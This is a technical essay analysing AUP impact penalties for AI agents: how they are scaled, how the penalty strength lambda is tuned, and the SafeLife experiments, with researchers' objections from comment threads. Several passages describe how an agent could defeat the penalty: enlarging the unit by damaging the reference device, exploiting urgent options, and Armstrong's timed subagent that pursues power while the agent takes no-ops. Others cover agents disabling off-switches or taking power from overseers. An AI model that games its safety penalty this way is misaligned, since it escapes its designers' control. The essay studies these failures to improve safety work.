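Suppose making a paperclip has a raw penalty of 0.001 and some other action has a raw penalty of 0.1. Dividing the second by the first gives the action a scaled penalty of 100. If the agent then becomes much more powerful and both raw penalties fall by a factor of 100, to 0.00001 and 0.001, the scaled penalty is still 100. The division cancels any factor the two penalties share, just as it cancels the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards.

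The penalties for an action and the reference action share a factor when both use up the same kind of resource. Let V(E) be the agent's attainable utility when it has E units of energy. Losing a small amount of energy e lowers V by about V′(E)·e, where V′(E) is the value of one more unit of energy. When both actions use little energy, dividing one penalty by the other cancels V′(E) and leaves the ratio of the two amounts of energy.

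In this invented example, the agent's attainable utility is E/(E + 1000) of the ceiling. Making a paperclip takes 1 unit of energy, and a careless action wastes 100.

| Energy held | Share of ceiling | Raw penalty, paperclip | Raw penalty, careless action | Careless action in paperclips | Careless action on the no-op scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.00025 | 0.026 | 105 | 0.053 |
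| 9,000 | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 101 | 0.0011 |
| 99,000 | 0.99 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.00001 |

On the no-op scale, the penalty for the same waste falls more than five-thousandfold. Measured in paperclips, it hardly moves.

The paperclip unit also puts Turner's two gains in the right order here. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 of the ceiling counts as about 1,600 paperclips, measured at the agent's starting level. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 counts as about 9,000, because a paperclip has so little effect by then. This result depends on the curve chosen for V, and an agent exactly at the ceiling would still register no gain.

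*Towards a New Impact Measure* applies the idea to an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware. Since the agent keeps re-estimating the unit, its budget should stay about the same. It might still make several times as many paperclips by using that budget more efficiently. The post also considers an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe. This agent could reverse anything it did, so the reference action would have no impact and the unit would be zero. A separate rule then makes the agent do nothing. Turner counts this as passing the test but calls the result trivial.

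### Protecting the unit

An agent could enlarge the unit by, for example, damaging the device so that each paperclip wastes a lot of energy. In the post, any action that the agent expects to raise the unit gets a penalty of 1.01, which is just above the most that u_A can give, so the action always scores worse than waiting.

Rohin Shah, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter* and works on AI safety at DeepMind, asked in the comments how the agent would tell which actions raise the unit. Turner suggested counting any action that strictly increases the expected penalty of the reference action. Shah replied that this would probably rule out half of all actions, and Turner acknowledged that this was a good point.

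In the energy example, the rule is even stricter. The less energy the agent has, the more it is affected by spending the energy needed to make a paperclip. Every action that spends energy, including making the paperclip, therefore raises the unit slightly and gets the 1.01 penalty. A usable version would have to tolerate small increases, and the agent could then raise the unit through many increases too small to trigger the penalty.

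The post's other safeguards make the unit smaller. The agent can consider 50 similar mild actions instead of one and use the smallest nonzero penalty among them. This guards against a reference action that happens to have a large impact, for example because the device shares a power line with a hospital. It also helps if one device runs out of wire and stops responding to the signal. If that were the only device, the unit would be zero, and the rule for that case would stop the agent from doing anything.

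The agent can also use the smallest nonzero unit it has ever calculated. The unit then only needs to be no larger than the impact of a paperclip, and an error that makes it too small makes the agent more cautious. No action can raise this recorded minimum, so the 1.01 rule becomes mostly unnecessary. The rule would still matter if the unit were about to fall and the agent could prevent that.

### A minimum that only falls

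The post keeps the minimum so that the unit tracks current circumstances, even if the agent forms strange beliefs about when it will shut down. But a minimum can only fall. Suppose the powerful agent in the first example later loses its extra resources. The raw penalty is again 0.001 for making a paperclip and 0.1 for the other action. The recorded unit is still 0.00001, so the other action now has a penalty of 10,000 units instead of 100. The penalties for almost all actions stay too high for the agent to take them, even though its gain in power was temporary.

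A fault in the device can do the same. If it jams and the signal uses only a thousandth of the normal amount of electricity, the agent records a unit about a thousand times too small, and repairing the device doesn't restore the old unit.

Estimation errors make this worse. Suppose the agent has one auxiliary goal, and 50 reference actions each have a true impact of 0.00001. The errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.00001. The smallest of the 50 estimated changes averages about 4% of the true impact, so an action that should receive a penalty of 100 receives about 2,400. If the agent makes new estimates with new errors for 1,000 steps, the recorded minimum falls to about 0.004% of the true impact, and the penalty for the same action rises to more than two million. The agent would gradually stop acting even though nothing in the world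 had changed.

With many goals, errors can instead make the unit too large. With the 30 noisy goals in the previous section, even an action that changes nothing had an average raw penalty of about 24. Suppose a paperclip's true penalty is 3 and another action's is 300. The other action's scaled penalty should be 100 units but is only about 12. Using the smallest of 50 estimates lowers the unit only to about 17, which raises the scaled penalty to about 18. A unit that is too large is more dangerous than one that is too small, because the budget then allows several times as much damage as the designer intended.

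A designer can detect both problems by including a fake reference action known to have no effect. If its estimated penalty is close to the paperclip's, the unit is mostly noise.

### When the two impacts shrink at different rates

The cancellation works for wasted energy because making a paperclip also uses energy. Other side effects can relate differently to the agent's power.

Suppose breaking a vase has a raw penalty of 0.1 however much energy the agent has. In the energy example, this becomes a penalty of about 400 paperclips at the lowest level of power and about a million at the highest, so a budget of 200 protects the vase throughout. But as the agent gains power, the budget also rules out more useful work with a fixed effect. A job with a raw penalty of 0.01 has a penalty of 40 paperclips at first, which the budget allows, but 1,000 once the agent reaches 0.9 of the ceiling, which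 exceeds the budget.

The opposite happens when the agent gets better at repairs. In the earlier example, faster repairs lowered the loss from 0.33 of the ceiling to 0.02. If the improvement comes from skill and the agent has no more energy than before, making a paperclip may keep the same impact, say 0.001 of the ceiling. The penalty for the damage is then 330 units before the improvement and 20 afterwards. With a budget of 100, the agent would at first refuse to cause the damage but later be willing to.

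The designer can instead choose a reference action whose impact grows with that of the agent's work. In the warehouse example, extra equipment raises the raw penalty of a routine forklift reassignment from 0.5 to 50. If one routine reassignment is the unit, its scaled penalty is 1 in both warehouses, and work continues. But a broken vase with a fixed raw penalty of 10 has a scaled penalty of 20 in the small warehouse and 0.2 in the large one, the same hundredfold drop as on the no-op scale. If the unit is a paperclip, whose impact is fixed, the vase's scaled penalty stays the same but the reassignment's grows a hundredfold. No single reference action can hold both penalties steady, so the designer has to decide which matters more.

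The length of a time step also changes how much the agent can do within its budget. If a single action raises an attainable utility by 5 and then lowers it by 5, the net change is zero and adds no penalty. If the rise and the fall are separate actions, the total penalty is 10. Dividing behavior into finer actions can therefore raise the total penalty but never lower it, while making the paperclip still counts as one action. A designer who doubles the speed of a robot's control loop may have to choose N again.

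### When nothing except the paperclip is allowed

Shah's main objection was that the agent might not be able to do anything useful. People may understand and accept the reference action, while any other action makes them slightly more likely to turn the agent off. Even a small change in the probability of shutdown affects all the auxiliary goals.

For an agent close to its maximum attainable utility, changing the chance of shutdown by 0.1 percentage points has a raw penalty of about 0.001. If making a paperclip also has a raw penalty of 0.001, dividing by it gives a scaled penalty of 1. If the agent's growing power has lowered the paperclip's penalty to 0.00001, the scaled penalty is 100. Shutdown remains a total loss however powerful the agent is, so this problem gets worse as the paperclip's penalty shrinks.

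The unit of impact, which is the penalty for making a paperclip, leaves out these delayed effects. For ordinary actions, the agent uses the larger of two penalties, one measured immediately and one measured after it has waited out the rest of the plan. The second can include people's reactions. For the paperclip, the agent uses only the immediate penalty, because the unit is meant to isolate the resources used to make one.

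Turner had already noted in the post that most actions would slightly shift the probability of shutdown, and thought this could be useful. If people commit in advance to leaving the agent on unless it misbehaves, an action they approve of barely changes that probability and so fits within the agent's budget, while an action they would dislike incurs a large penalty. Turner repeated this in reply to Shah but admitted that the effect might be too restrictive. The commitment is essential because the penalty applies to changes in either direction. Without it, an action that pleased people and made shutdown less likely would also use up the budget.

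Shah thought this was a partial answer. People might badly want the agent to deflect an asteroid, but their approval wouldn't make the action low-impact. And the more the method relies on approval, the less it meets Turner's own requirement that an impact measure shouldn't depend on human values. Shah doubted that any impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the agent do useful work. For example, a flat penalty of 1.01 for every action except waiting would satisfy nearly all of Turner's published requirements, because none of them required the agent to be useful.

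Shah also expected the minimum over 50 actions to make paralysis more likely. Turner had concentrated on ruling out bad plans and agreed that the design should be more lenient, but thought it was far too early to call the problem unsolvable after two months of work by one person. An update in the comments on *Towards a New Impact Measure* tentatively describes a new way of calculating the long-term penalty that would remove the noise from shutdown probabilities and stop finer actions from raising the total. Turner later wrote that Shah's three requirements were about right.

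The 2019 paper still allows a reference action as the scale, but its experiments used only the no-op total, so they don't show whether an agent with a paperclip budget would get any work done.

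## Dividing by the advantage of acting over doing nothing

A paperclip budget requires the designer to choose a reference action, keep the device working and stop the agent from tampering with the unit. In 2020 Turner proposed a denominator that needs no device and no auxiliary goals. It is the *advantage of acting*, meaning the value of the best available action minus the value of the no-op, both for the agent's own task:

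V(s) − Q(s,∅).

Turner wanted a penalty that would not shrink as a very capable agent gained power. The new denominator was the third of four changes to the 2019 formula, and the other three changed the numerator.

### Four changes to the formula

Turner starts from the 2019 penalty with survival, the goal of staying switched on, as its only auxiliary goal. Survival is a good stand-in for power because gathering resources and avoiding shutdown both help an agent stay on. But a very capable agent could gain any amount of power for its real task while keeping its attainable utility for survival the same. It might do this by building a machine that monitors its behavior and, whenever the agent seems to be pursuing survival, limits the agent to the prospects it started with.

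The first change therefore replaces the auxiliary goal with the task reward R. Turner relies here on the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, the idea that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. The agent wants power in order to do better on R, so a penalty on becoming better able to achieve R should remove the reason. No machine can separate R from itself. From here on, V and Q refer to the agent's own task, and the penalty is

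λ · |Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅)| / Q(s,∅).

This version also penalizes the agent for collecting ordinary reward. An action that earns a reward of 1 now and doesn't affect the future has a raw penalty of 1, although it brings no power. Let F(s,a) be the expected value of V in the next state, so that Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γF(s,a). The second change drops the immediate reward from the numerator, leaving |F(s,a) − F(s,∅)|. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if grabbing reward one step at a time is safe, because the penalty no longer covers it.

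The third change replaces the denominator Q(s,∅) with V(s) − Q(s,∅). If this difference is zero because doing nothing is the best option, the agent does nothing.

The last change removes the penalty for losses. Losses mattered when random goals stood in for the one the designers should have specified, but an agent already has its own reasons to avoid losses on R. A mild plan also often means passing up the best one, which lowers F, and Turner didn't want to discourage that. The result is

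λ · max(F(s,a) − F(s,∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s,∅)).

This final version is equation 5 in Turner's numbering, where equation 1 is the 2019 formula and equations 2 to 5 are its revisions. It takes little compute because the agent needs value estimates only for the task it is already learning.

### What cancels, and what the best action costs

If the designer replaces R with cR + b and rewards continue forever, c and b cancel because the numerator and denominator are now both differences. The designer still has to multiply λ by c.

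The best action, a\*, has the value V(s) = R(s,a\*) + γF(s,a\*). If it earns the same immediate reward as doing nothing, the rewards cancel in the denominator and leave γ(F(s,a\*) − F(s,∅)). The scaled penalty is then 1/γ. After multiplying by λ, the penalty for the best action is λ/γ, or about λ when γ is close to 1, whether the action raises the agent's prospects by half the ceiling or by a millionth of it.

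Two invented cases compare the denominators. Values are fractions of the ceiling, with immediate reward ignored and γ close to 1.

| After doing nothing | After the best action | After the chosen action | Scaled penalty, no-op scale | Scaled penalty, advantage of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.9900 | 0.9910 | 0.9905 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The two denominators nearly agree in the first case. In the second they differ by a factor of about a thousand, because the new one depends on the gain that was available, not on how much the agent already had. Turner's two gains, from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 0.99, would both have a scaled penalty of 1 if each came from the best action available. That is an improvement on 0.8 and 0.1, but Turner thought the second gain should count for more than the first.

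Turner describes the penalty as generally no larger than λ. But it can be larger when an action gives up reward now for more later. Suppose waiting earns 1 on this step, while upgrading a machine earns nothing now and adds 1.2 in later reward. The advantage of acting is only 0.2, so the scaled penalty for upgrading is about 6. This seems to be a strength of the formula, since giving up income to build capacity is a common way to gain power.

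### The off-switch test

Turner checked equation 5 in one environment, the Correction gridworld. The model-free agent disables its off-switch at any λ up to 1 under the 2019 formula, but only up to 0.125 under equation 5, so a much smaller λ is enough to prevent this.

Reaching the goal no longer has a penalty, because it ends the episode and leaves the agent with nothing further to gain. Each move leading there now has a penalty of about λ, so a plan with eight such moves is worth roughly 1 − 8λ, which falls to zero at λ = 0.125.

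But that calculation doesn't mention the off-switch. Take an empty corridor with no switch, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the far end and the episode then stops. Every move except the last costs λ/γ. At γ = 0.996, the agent sets out only if λ is below these values:

| Moves to the goal | Highest λ at which the agent sets out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.12 |
| 21 | 0.05 |
| 101 | 0.008 |

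A λ just high enough to stop the agent from disabling the off-switch in Turner's test would also stop it from walking nine cells down an empty corridor. The test is therefore weak evidence that equation 5 treats disabling an off-switch as a gain in power. The agent may leave the switch alone only because it has become reluctant to do anything that takes several steps.

A reader raised a similar worry with Turner, giving the example of a paperclip-making robot that has to move its arm toward the wire before it can make anything. Turner replied that the agent adds up reward over time, so it may accept some unrewarded moves. But Turner agreed that equation 5 penalizes an agent for moving toward its objective, called this weird, and gave it as one reason for being dissatisfied with the formula.

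Shah had found the same pattern more generally. In a predictable world where reward depends only on the state and some action is always better than waiting, every step of the best plan incurs a penalty of λ/γ. Shah concluded that these penalties add up to infinity, so the agent could never follow the best plan indefinitely. His sum doesn't discount the penalties, however. If they are discounted like rewards, the total is λ/(γ(1−γ)), or about 251λ at γ = 0.996, while a task with a reward of at most 1 per step can yield no more than 250. The best plan is therefore ruled out whenever λ is 1 or more, and possibly at lower values. Shah's objection still holds after this correction, because whether the agent may follow the best plan should depend on whether that plan gains power, and under this penalty the plan's effect on power makes no difference.

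Shah also tried a fixed denominator, in a world that stays the same when the agent waits. If the agent never does worse than waiting, equation 5 then amounts to subtracting a fixed multiple of V(s) in every state the agent enters, so the agent avoids good states in proportion to how good they are. Shah thought both versions had more in common with *satisficing* (settling for a good enough result) or *quantilization* (choosing at random from the better options) than with a measure of power, and he preferred those methods because they are simpler.

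Equation 5 does better on tasks that give reward at every step. Suppose the floor-polishing robot's task is to polish, with a reward of 0.1 per step by hand and 1 per step with the machine, and γ is 0.9. Polishing by hand incurs no penalty because it leaves the robot with the same prospects as waiting would. Picking up the machine incurs a single penalty of 1.11λ. The machine plan is worth 9 before the penalty and polishing by hand is worth 1, so the robot keeps working by hand if λ is above 7.2. Turner wanted agents to behave this way, working with the resources they have and not acquiring more.

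A more patient robot needs a much larger λ to deter it from picking up the machine. At γ = 0.996, the two plans are worth 249 and 25, but the penalty for picking up the machine is still only about λ, so λ has to exceed 223. With λ that large, the robot would never walk even two cells to collect a single reward of 1.

### One urgent option makes other gains cheap

One commenter on Turner's proposal pointed out that when the denominator depends on the best available action, the agent can lower its penalties by having an excellent option and not taking it. In the earlier example, an action that raised the agent from 0.9900 to 0.9905 had a scaled penalty of 0.5 when the best action would have reached 0.9910. If the best action would have reached 0.9950 instead, the denominator would be 0.005 and the scaled penalty for the same gain would be 0.1.

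The commenter expected an agent to exploit this by concentrating its best opportunities into particular steps. For example, the agent might give up the chance to colonize distant galaxies if that reduced the penalty for taking complete control of the Milky Way.

The excellent option has to be urgent to make the denominator large. The denominator, V(s) − Q(s,∅), measures what the agent loses by waiting one step, and an offer that will still be open on the next step adds almost nothing to it. Suppose a supplier has a standing offer of a second warehouse, and the agent asks the supplier to withdraw it after tomorrow. The request has no penalty, because the agent can still accept in time and its prospects haven't improved. On the last day the denominator is large, so the agent can make a smaller gain elsewhere with a reduced penalty while it lets the offer lapse.

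Immediate reward can have the same effect, because the denominator includes it and the numerator does not. Suppose the best action raises the agent's later prospects by 0.1 and earns no immediate reward. Its scaled penalty is about 1. If the same action also earns a reward of 1 on this step, the advantage of acting rises to about 1.1 and the scaled penalty falls to about 0.09, even though the gain in power is the same.

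Turner replied to the commenter that the reward can be bounded between 0 and 1, so no option can be arbitrarily good. This helps. When an action raises later prospects by 10 instead of 0.1, an extra reward of 1 lowers its scaled penalty only to 0.91. Bounding also limits the effect of an urgent option, since no action can take the agent past its ceiling. The denominator can't exceed the agent's remaining headroom, which is 0.01 in the example, so the scaled penalty for the gain of 0.0005 can't fall below 0.05, though that is still only a tenth of the original 0.5.

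Turner also replied that the method needs a wide gap between the penalties for catastrophic plans and those for reasonable ones. Turner expected such a gap to exist, because an agent could probably earn at least a fifth of its maximum by doing what people want. Turner wasn't sure what would happen if a reasonable plan would earn very little, perhaps because some disaster is coming anyway.

Turner also agreed that the denominator was the least principled part of equation 5. The other changes followed from the idea of achieving R without becoming more able to achieve it, but the denominator came from thinking about which rescaling would make sense in many situations and be hard to game. The commenter had little trust in this method and wanted explicit conditions that would rule out more of the alternatives.

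### Small errors in a small denominator

The advantage of acting is usually small compared with V(s) and Q(s,∅), the values it is calculated from. If an opportunity will still be there on the next step, waiting reduces its value by a fraction of about 1−γ, or 0.4% at γ = 0.996. The agent therefore has to estimate two large, nearly equal numbers and subtract one from the other.

The next table uses the earlier case again, where doing nothing gives 0.9900, the chosen action gives 0.9905 and the best action gives 0.9910. Only the estimate for the best action is wrong.

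| Estimate for the best action | Denominator | Scaled penalty for the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9920 | 0.0020 | 0.25 |
| 0.9910 (correct) | 0.0010 | 0.5 |
| 0.9905 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| 0.9901 | 0.0001 | 5 |
| 0.9900 | 0 | undefined |

(In the last two rows the agent would really take the chosen action to be the best one, if it used a single consistent set of estimates. The errors in those rows need V and Q to come from separate estimates, as they do in many learning systems.)

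An error of less than a tenth of a percent multiplies the penalty by ten, whereas the same error in the no-op scale would change it by about a tenth of a percent.

Using one consistent set of estimates prevents the most extreme values but introduces a bias, because V(s) is then the highest of several noisy estimates and is probably too high. Suppose the agent has five equally good actions, including the no-op. The true denominator is zero, so the agent should do nothing. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the estimated denominator averages 1.16σ. The no-op has the highest estimate only one time in five. The rest of the time, the agent sees an advantage to acting that doesn't exist, and the rule for a zero denominator doesn't apply.

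Turner and colleagues suspected that a noisy auxiliary reward had made the penalty less meaningful in SafeLife, even though their formula had no denominator to magnify the noise. They suggested learning the difference between acting and waiting directly. This would suit equation 5 well, because its denominator is also such a difference, but it would not help when the true advantage is smaller than the remaining error.

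### An agent that limits its own future actions

An agent that can restrict its own future actions can change both sides of the comparison, because V and Q depend on what the agent will be able to do later. Armstrong made this objection to the 2020 formula, using a problem that a commenter called Ofer had spotted.

The clearest example involves a *subagent*, a second machine that the agent builds and programs to pursue R. Turner had argued that measuring R itself prevents the agent from using a subagent to avoid the penalty. To keep the penalty at zero, the subagent would have to limit the agent's ability to achieve R, which is the agent's own goal. A commenter replied that the subagent only has to make all of the agent's own actions equally good, and can then pursue R without restraint. The agent's attainable utility stays high because it includes whatever the subagent will collect, and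 the agent's actions don't change it.

Building the subagent would normally raise the agent's prospects compared with pausing, so it would be penalized. Armstrong showed that the agent could avoid this penalty too, by programming the subagent to behave differently depending on when it is finished.

| | Turn N | Turn N + 1 | Turn N + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent builds without stopping | Subagent finished | Subagent holds the agent still | Subagent starts pursuing R |
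| The agent pauses for one turn | Still unfinished | Subagent finished | Subagent starts pursuing R |

The subagent starts work on the same turn in both rows, so at each turn of construction, building and pausing lead to the same expected reward, and the penalty for building is zero. Once the subagent exists, the agent can take the no-op forever, which has no penalty by definition, while the subagent gains as much power as it can.

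Changing the denominator doesn't help, because a penalty of zero is still zero when divided by any positive number. If the denominator is also zero, the agent must do nothing. This requirement could block construction, but only if no other action were even slightly better than doing nothing. It wouldn't interfere after construction, when the plan is for the agent to do nothing anyway.

*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* explains when an agent has a reason to restrict its own later choices. If a penalty depends only on the previous and current states, it is part of the reward function, and the agent gains nothing from such restrictions. A stepwise comparison with inaction has this form as long as the set of actions the agent could take stays fixed. If the agent can change that set, it can change the penalty without changing anything the designers care about. One way to do this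 is through a subagent. Armstrong also mentions a rock that blocks the agent's path, and Odysseus having himself tied to the mast.

Choosing a different baseline action is unlikely to solve the problem. Turner thought a random action would work as well as the no-op, provided it didn't systematically help the agent. One commenter hoped that a random baseline would also stop the agent from using a subagent to get around the penalty, since the agent would have to either accept a large penalty or give its subagent random orders, but then noticed that the agent could arrange for most of its actions to have the same effect on the subagent.

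Armstrong was surprised that the part of AUP that discourages an agent from lowering its power seemed to hold up. Equation 5 removes that part and keeps the penalty on gains, which the subagent defeats. Turner largely accepted the objection. At the end of the post series containing equation 5, he gave only a 25% chance that any simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

### What the agent's own reward leaves out

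Replacing the auxiliary goals with R also discards what made them useful for preventing side effects. Krakovna objected that the agent's reward is usually a poor approximation of what people want, since otherwise nobody would need an impact penalty. Random goals at least cover many outcomes that might matter to someone. She argued that an agent measured only by its own reward cannot avoid side effects even in principle.

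This can go badly in the room with the vase. Suppose the original task gives a reward of 1 for every step at the exit, and γ = 0.9. Stepping onto the vase brings the robot closer to the exit and incurs a penalty of 1.11λ, while the last move incurs none. Going around the vase incurs that 1.11λ penalty twice, because the longer route has more steps that make progress.

| Route | Task reward | Total discounted penalty |
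|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 9 | 1.11λ |
| Around the vase | 7.29 | 1.90λ |

Equation 5 penalizes the safe route more than the destructive one, so no value of λ makes the robot go around. When λ is above 8.1, the robot stays where it is.

An experiment in SafeLife provides some evidence. At a reviewer's suggestion, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used the task reward as the auxiliary reward. The agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as an agent with no penalty, because changes in its ability to do the task were unrelated to the damage it caused. The penalty kept the absolute value and had no denominator, so the experiment tests only the first of the four changes, not equation 5 as a whole.

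Turner replied to Krakovna that equation 5 was never meant for such environments. A superintelligent agent would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, so the urgent problem is to stop it from taking that power. Turner thinks random auxiliary goals don't solve this either, because a capable agent could build a device that keeps its attainable utility for those goals constant while it takes over.

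Krakovna doubted that catastrophe requires power-seeking. She described an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic. If the pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, equation 5 doesn't penalize the AI for causing it, but would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks.

Shah questioned whether equation 5 measures power. An agent with accurate beliefs never expects its prospects for R to rise, and it no longer has auxiliary goals whose prospects change as it acts, so only the difference between continuing the plan and pausing for a step remains.

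Turner tried to explain the intention with the example of a factory manager whose boss wants many paperclips this month but will fire the manager for increasing production capacity. Shah thought the example worked only because it named the forbidden things. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or switch to a steel with fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions but didn't answer them at the time.

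Krakovna also expected that an agent under equation 5 would either pursue its reward in full or do nothing, depending on λ. The corridor agent behaves this way, but the robot polishing by hand does not. She proposed a test with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate, it does so while taking over the world, or it does nothing. With a good penalty, the agent should just put the strawberry on the plate at some λ, instead of switching directly from taking over the world to doing nothing. Turner agreed that more experiments would be worthwhile, but the off-switch gridworld remained the only published check of equation 5 at that point.

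When Turner finished the series in 2020, they gave a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, penalizing gains in the agent's own attainable utility was better than penalizing gains for other goals. About a year later, Turner instead thought that penalizing the average gain across many goals creates more sensible incentives.

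## Setting the penalty's strength, with a denominator or without one

The designer still has to choose λ, whatever the denominator. If λ is too low, the agent causes damage, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. Setting λ too high is the safer mistake, because the designer can lower it and try again, whereas some damage is permanent. Turner and colleagues therefore suggested in 2019 that designers decrease λ until the agent becomes effective, which lowers the risk of deploying an agent that isn't conservative enough. In 2020 Turner calculated how much room for error this procedure leaves.

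### Relaxing the penalty until the agent is useful

Turner compares whole plans. A plan's utility u is its total discounted task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its impact I is its total discounted penalty before multiplication by λ. The agent chooses the plan with the highest u − λI. Turner writes this as u − I/R, where R = 1/λ is the *impact allowance*, so raising R relaxes the penalty.

At a very high λ, the agent does nothing. As λ falls, the agent switches from one plan to a more ambitious one when

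λ < (u′ − u)/(I′ − I),

where u′ and I′ belong to the more ambitious plan. The right-hand side is the extra utility gained per unit of extra impact. Turner illustrates this with chores. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route pays $11.25 an hour on average, but someone who could mow the lawn instead earns only $25 more for three more hours, or $8.33 an hour. A person who values an hour at $10 should therefore mow the lawn.

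Turner proves that as λ falls, each new plan adds less utility per unit of extra impact. A designer who keeps relaxing the penalty after the agent has become useful therefore gains less and less, while catastrophic plans come closer to being worthwhile.

### The buffer between reasonable and catastrophic plans

The procedure is safe if the agent reaches a reasonable plan well before a catastrophic one becomes optimal. In Turner's example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in utility by 0.3. Suppose the reasonable plans have utilities from 0.4 to 0.7 and impacts of at most 1, so catastrophes have impacts of at least 10.

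Once λ falls to 0.3, the best reasonable plan scores at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it beats every plan too useless to count as reasonable. A catastrophe scores at most 1 − 10λ, even if it earns the highest possible utility, so it can't beat doing nothing until λ is below 0.1. When λ is between 0.1 and 0.3, the agent is useful and no catastrophe is optimal. Catastrophic plans become optimal only when the impact allowance is 3 times the level at which reasonable plans do.

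In general, this guaranteed buffer is the ratio of the impacts multiplied by the difference in utility, here 10 × 0.3 = 3. Turner also gives a tighter bound, because a catastrophe has to beat a reasonable plan as well as doing nothing. If the worst reasonable plan has utility 0.4, the catastrophe beats it only when 1 − 10λ > 0.4 − λ, or λ is below about 0.067. This raises the buffer to 4.5.

The buffer also limits how fast the designer can relax the penalty. Halving λ at each test can't skip a safe range whose ends differ by a factor of 3, but dividing it by 10 can. A designer who went from 0.5 to 0.05 would never see the agent behave reasonably. The starting point matters too, because the buffer is a ratio and can't be used to tell whether a particular λ is safe. Turner suggests starting with an allowance equal to the impact of one paperclip and adding the same amount each time. If useful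 work has the impact of a million paperclips, reaching it this way takes a million tests, whereas doubling the allowance each time takes about 20.

One commenter preferred a hard limit on impact over a penalty, giving the example of a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Turner replied that utility can't exceed 1, but agreed that the criterion is simpler for a hard limit, where the buffer is the ratio of the impacts, or 10 in this example. Turner still preferred the penalty, partly because it tends to make catastrophes optimal later than a limit would.

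The criterion doesn't specify the ratio of 10. Turner acknowledges that designers would have to estimate it informally, and some versions of AUP can't reach that ratio. Under the no-op scale, finishing a task that ends the episode has an impact of 1, and so does destroying every auxiliary ability in a single action. A plan that does both has an impact of about 2, only twice that of a plan that just finishes the task.

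However, a small ratio doesn't prove that relaxing λ will fail. In the vase room at γ = 0.996, breaking the vase and then leaving has only about a third more impact than going around it. Yet almost any λ below 1 is safe there, because breaking the vase gains the robot less than 0.01 in task reward. The criterion is stricter than this example requires because it also has to cover a catastrophe that earns the full task reward of 1.

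### How growth in power uses up the buffer

Turner's criterion describes an agent at one level of power. Suppose the designer relaxes λ to 0.3, finds the agent useful and leaves the setting alone. The agent then gains power, and the scale that divides every impact grows by a factor of k. Reasonable plans now have impacts of at most 1/k, and catastrophes may have impacts as low as 10/k, so both ends of the safe range for λ rise by the same factor.

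| Growth in the scale, k | Guaranteed safe and useful range of λ | If λ is still 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Safe, with a buffer of 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Safe, with a buffer of 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | At the limit |
| 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | A catastrophic plan may be optimal |

The guarantee for a fixed λ holds only while k is below 3. If the designer had relaxed λ further, to 0.15, it would hold only until k reached 1.5. An agent whose scale doubles every six months would reach k = 3 in about nine and a half months. The robot that received new equipment in the earlier test passed that limit at once, since its scale went from 19 to 100.

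In this simple case, the range moves but doesn't get narrower, so the designer can restore the old behavior by multiplying λ by k. But some penalties don't shrink with the others, such as the no-op scale's fixed penalty of 1 for ending the episode. In the gridworlds, a designer who starts at the default λ of 0.67 can therefore raise it only by half before the agent stops finishing its task, and can't correct for any growth in power beyond that.

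The impact of ordinary work may also grow with the agent, as it did in the warehouse. If the raw penalty for reasonable plans grows k-fold while that for a catastrophe stays the same, the ratio between them falls from 10 to 10/k. The buffer falls from 3 to 3/k, and at k = 3 no λ is guaranteed to work. Dividing both penalties by the same number doesn't help, because that number cancels out of the ratio.

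### SafeLife, where the penalty had no scale

If λ needs adjusting anyway, a designer might leave out the denominator, as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife in 2020. The agent earned reward for tasks such as building patterns of gray cells, and the researchers separately measured how much it disturbed existing green patterns. Disturbing one pattern added about 4 to the agent's side effect score.

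In training, the agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps to collect images for the network that supplied its one auxiliary reward. It spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward. For the last 3.9 million steps, it trained on the task reward minus the penalty, while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

Raising λ during training reverses the procedure for deployment. Turner and colleagues explain that if λ is too large, the agent doesn't have time to adapt its behavior and escapes the penalty by doing nothing. A low λ at the start lets it learn the task first. This makes sense in a simulation, where damage during training doesn't matter. An agent learning in a real factory would do its damage early, when the penalty is weakest.

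The researchers then varied the final λ on one of the four tasks. The last column of the table shows the side effect score divided by the reward.

| Final λ | Side effect score | Reward | Side effects per 10 units of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

At a strength of 0.1, the penalty cut side effects almost in half and left 98% of the reward. Above that, side effects continued to fall, but reward fell faster. The agent was doing less work rather than working more carefully. The sweep included no values between 0 and 0.1, so the best setting could be lower.

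SafeLife had no fixed boundary like the one at λ = 1 in the gridworlds, and the useful values of λ depended on the auxiliary reward. One variant replaced the network's output with a random weighting of the pixels, and Turner and colleagues list a λ of 0.001 for it, a hundredth of the value in the main setting. They warn that auxiliary rewards aren't comparable from one trial to another, so the same λ may have produced a stricter penalty in some trials than in others.

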